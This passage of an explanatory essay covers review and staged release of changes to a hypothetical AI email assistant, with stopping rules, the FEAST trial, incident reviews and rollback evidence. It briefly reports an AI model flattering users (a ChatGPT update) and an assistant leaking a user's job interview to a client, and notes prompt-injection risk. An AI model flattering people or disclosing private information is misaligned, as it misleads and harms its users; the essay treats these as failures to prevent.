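The problem would almost certainly go unnoticed in the first stage and would probably show up in the second. By then, about three or four people would have suffered damage, compared with about 350 in a week of full release.

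All of this assumes that the company hears about every damaging message. If it hears about only one in ten, it must send ten times as many messages to have the same chance of hearing about a damaging one. The assistant's team should make it easy for recipients to complain, for example with a link in each automatic message.

### Deciding when to stop

Somebody also has to decide when early results are bad enough to halt the release. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee examines the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue.

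According to FDA guidance, such a committee typically works under a written charter. The members should not be investigators in the trial or have serious conflicts of interest, and the sponsor should generally not see the comparative results before the trial ends. A short trial can include pauses so that the committee can check one group of participants before the next joins. FDA also says that stopping a trial early for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it early for benefit.

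A trial called FEAST shows why a company should write down its threshold for harm before it starts. In Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, doctors treated children who had severe fevers and poor circulation. Two-thirds got a rapid infusion of fluid, a routine treatment in rich countries, while the control group got only slower fluids, the usual local care. Todd, Heyderman and colleagues (2013), in *When enough is enough*, set out what the committee saw at each meeting:

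| Committee meeting | Children so far | Deaths within 48 hours, rapid infusion | Deaths within 48 hours, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2009 | 406 | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| October 2009 | 844 | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| January 2010 | 1,337 | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| July 2010 | 2,196 | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| January 2011 | 2,987 | 10.2% | 7.0% |

The early results pointed the wrong way. A company that saw a similarly good first week might have given the feature to everybody.

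The committee had agreed on a strict statistical threshold for stopping the trial if the infusion proved beneficial, but had set none for harm. It later decided that stopping for harm should require less evidence, but did not choose a number. In July 2010 it raised no objection when the trial's managers proposed doubling the fluid given in the first hour, because any comment might have revealed the results. Some investigators took the lack of objection as a sign that the treatment was working. The committee stopped the trial six months later, on evidence of harm that would not have met its threshold for benefit.

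A harm threshold might not have ended the trial much sooner, since the difference in July could still have been chance, but it would have given the committee a number to compare that difference with. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) write in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that trial protocols often leave their stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

For the email assistant, the company could give automatic sending to 100,000 users and withhold it from a similar group of 100,000. The comparison group is necessary because some people would complain about emails anyway. Suppose the first group makes 500 complaints in a week and the second makes 400. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is about √(500 + 400), or 30. The difference of 100 is about 3.3 standard errors.

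Some trials use three standard errors as their threshold. One, an Australian trial, introduced better rehabilitation after brain injury one site at a time, much like a staged release. Its committee could recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those under ordinary care by three standard errors, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way*. With such a strict threshold, how often the committee looks at the data makes little difference, according to the protocol for *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*.

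A company can use a lower threshold because pausing a software feature for a few days does little harm. But a low threshold and frequent checks produce false alarms. If the company checked each day's complaints separately for three weeks and paused at two standard errors, a harmless feature would have about a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With three weekly checks, the chance would be about 7 percent. Zhou and colleagues describe statistical methods that remain valid however often the tester checks the results, which would suit a company that wants to check daily.

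Before the first stage, somebody outside the product team could write these rules:

1. One confirmed serious harm, such as private files sent to a stranger, pauses the release the same day.
2. An excess of complaints of two standard errors at a weekly check pauses it until somebody outside the team has read them.
3. A stage lasts its full week and reaches its planned number of messages, even if the early results look excellent.

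### Harms that staged release can't catch

Some harms will get through every stage. They may take months to develop, or the people affected may never learn the cause. The company may also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its trial of the flattering ChatGPT update. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the chatbot's memory feature made the flattery worse. An effect that depends on what a chatbot remembers could take weeks to appear, so a short trial might miss it even with the right measurement.

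Criminals have little reason to write malicious emails for an assistant that only 1 percent of users have, but much more reason once everybody has it. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can resist prompt injection, and the company needs its own staff to attack the feature before release.

Other harms appear only when many people use a feature at once. For example, if most people's assistants answer one another, a small misunderstanding could produce thousands of messages before anybody reads one. If a single failure would be catastrophic, prior review has to prevent it, because waiting for it to happen to a trial user is unacceptable.

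### Learning from incidents

When harm gets through review, the company should find out how. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff discuss cases that went badly and try not to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI tools used by doctors. Reviewers first preserve the evidence, including what the user typed, what the AI produced, and which version was running. They then record what triggered the problem, how the system produced the risk, how it affected the patient's care, and what to change. Each change gets an owner and a timeline.

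A client's question prompted the assistant to tell the client about its user's job interview. The risk arose because the assistant combined the calendar with its memory and sent the reply without the user reading it. One fix would be to block calendar details in messages to people outside the company.

A safety panel should also record which tier the change went through and whether a reviewer could have foreseen the problem, so the company knows whether to fix its sorting or its reviews. If nobody could have foreseen it, better monitoring after release would probably help more than fixing either.

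The method makes sense, but there is little evidence on whether it prevents repeat incidents. Mui and colleagues tried it on only five illustrative cases. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the framework.

### Is fast rollback enough?

Many software engineers would object that prior review is a poor use of this effort, because a review panel mostly adds delay if a company releases small changes often, watches them closely and can undo them within minutes.

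DORA's research supports part of this argument. In its survey for *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required formal approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also found support for the idea that more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which makes each release riskier.

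The FCA's review also reflects poorly on such boards. They approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Firms with frequent releases had fewer incidents.

These findings are a good reason not to send all 200 changes to a panel, but a weaker reason to have no panel. DORA's results come from a survey, and an organisation with unreliable software may add approvals because of its failures. DORA's performance score also includes how fast and how often teams release software, so a slow approval lowers the score partly by definition. A failed change in this research is usually one that breaks the service, so a change that makes an assistant send private files to the wrong person could count as a success if the service keeps running.

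*Streamlining change approval*, DORA's current guidance, also calls treating all changes alike a common mistake, because people then can't concentrate on the changes that need attention. It recommends that colleagues review ordinary changes during development, with the help of automated tests, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. The invented company's process is close to this. It gives 80 percent of changes a quick check, and automated tests and a colleague in another team could probably do much of that checking.

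Rollback works well when the company notices the harm quickly and can reverse it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 2024 after 78 minutes, according to the times in Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

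CrowdStrike had also treated the update as routine. Such updates apparently got less testing before release than changes to the main software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and a buggy automated checker let the faulty one through. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company afterwards decided to release such updates to a small group first. Staged release would probably have limited this failure more than a panel's two-hour discussion, because the fault appeared as soon as computers received the update.

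How much a company relies on rollback should therefore depend on the type of harm. A summary feature that produces clumsy sentences can launch after a light check, because users will notice the problem and the company can switch the feature off. An email can't be unsent, so the assistant that sends emails on its own needs a full review before launch.

If full review takes too long, teams will save up their changes and submit them together. The company should track how long changes wait and how many changes each submission contains. If both rise, it should add reviewers or narrow the questions reviewers must answer before it adds another approval step.

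### Teams that game the light tier

Some product teams will surely learn which answers lead to light review and give those answers, though no good figures exist on how many. If honest answers would send 90 percent of harmful changes to full review, teams would have to steer nearly half of those into the light tier before the share reaching full review fell to the 49 percent break-even point. Teams can also mislead reviewers under equal review, when each change gets 36 minutes.

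The factual questions make lying harder, because the person confirming the tier can check the answers against the software's permissions. Each lightly reviewed change also has a one in ten chance of a random audit, so a team that mislabels ten changes has about a 65 percent chance that auditors will examine at least one. If they find a deliberately false answer, the company could send all of that team's changes to full review for three months. It should not apply this penalty to honest mistakes, since that would encourage teams to hide them.

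Some gaming of the review questions is welcome because it makes the feature safer, as when a team removes the assistant's permission to write to strangers purely to avoid a two-hour review. The harder case is a team that answers every question truthfully but knows of a danger the questions don't cover. An audit might catch this if the auditors test the feature itself, and the company can then add a question. Until then, every team that knows about the gap can exploit it.
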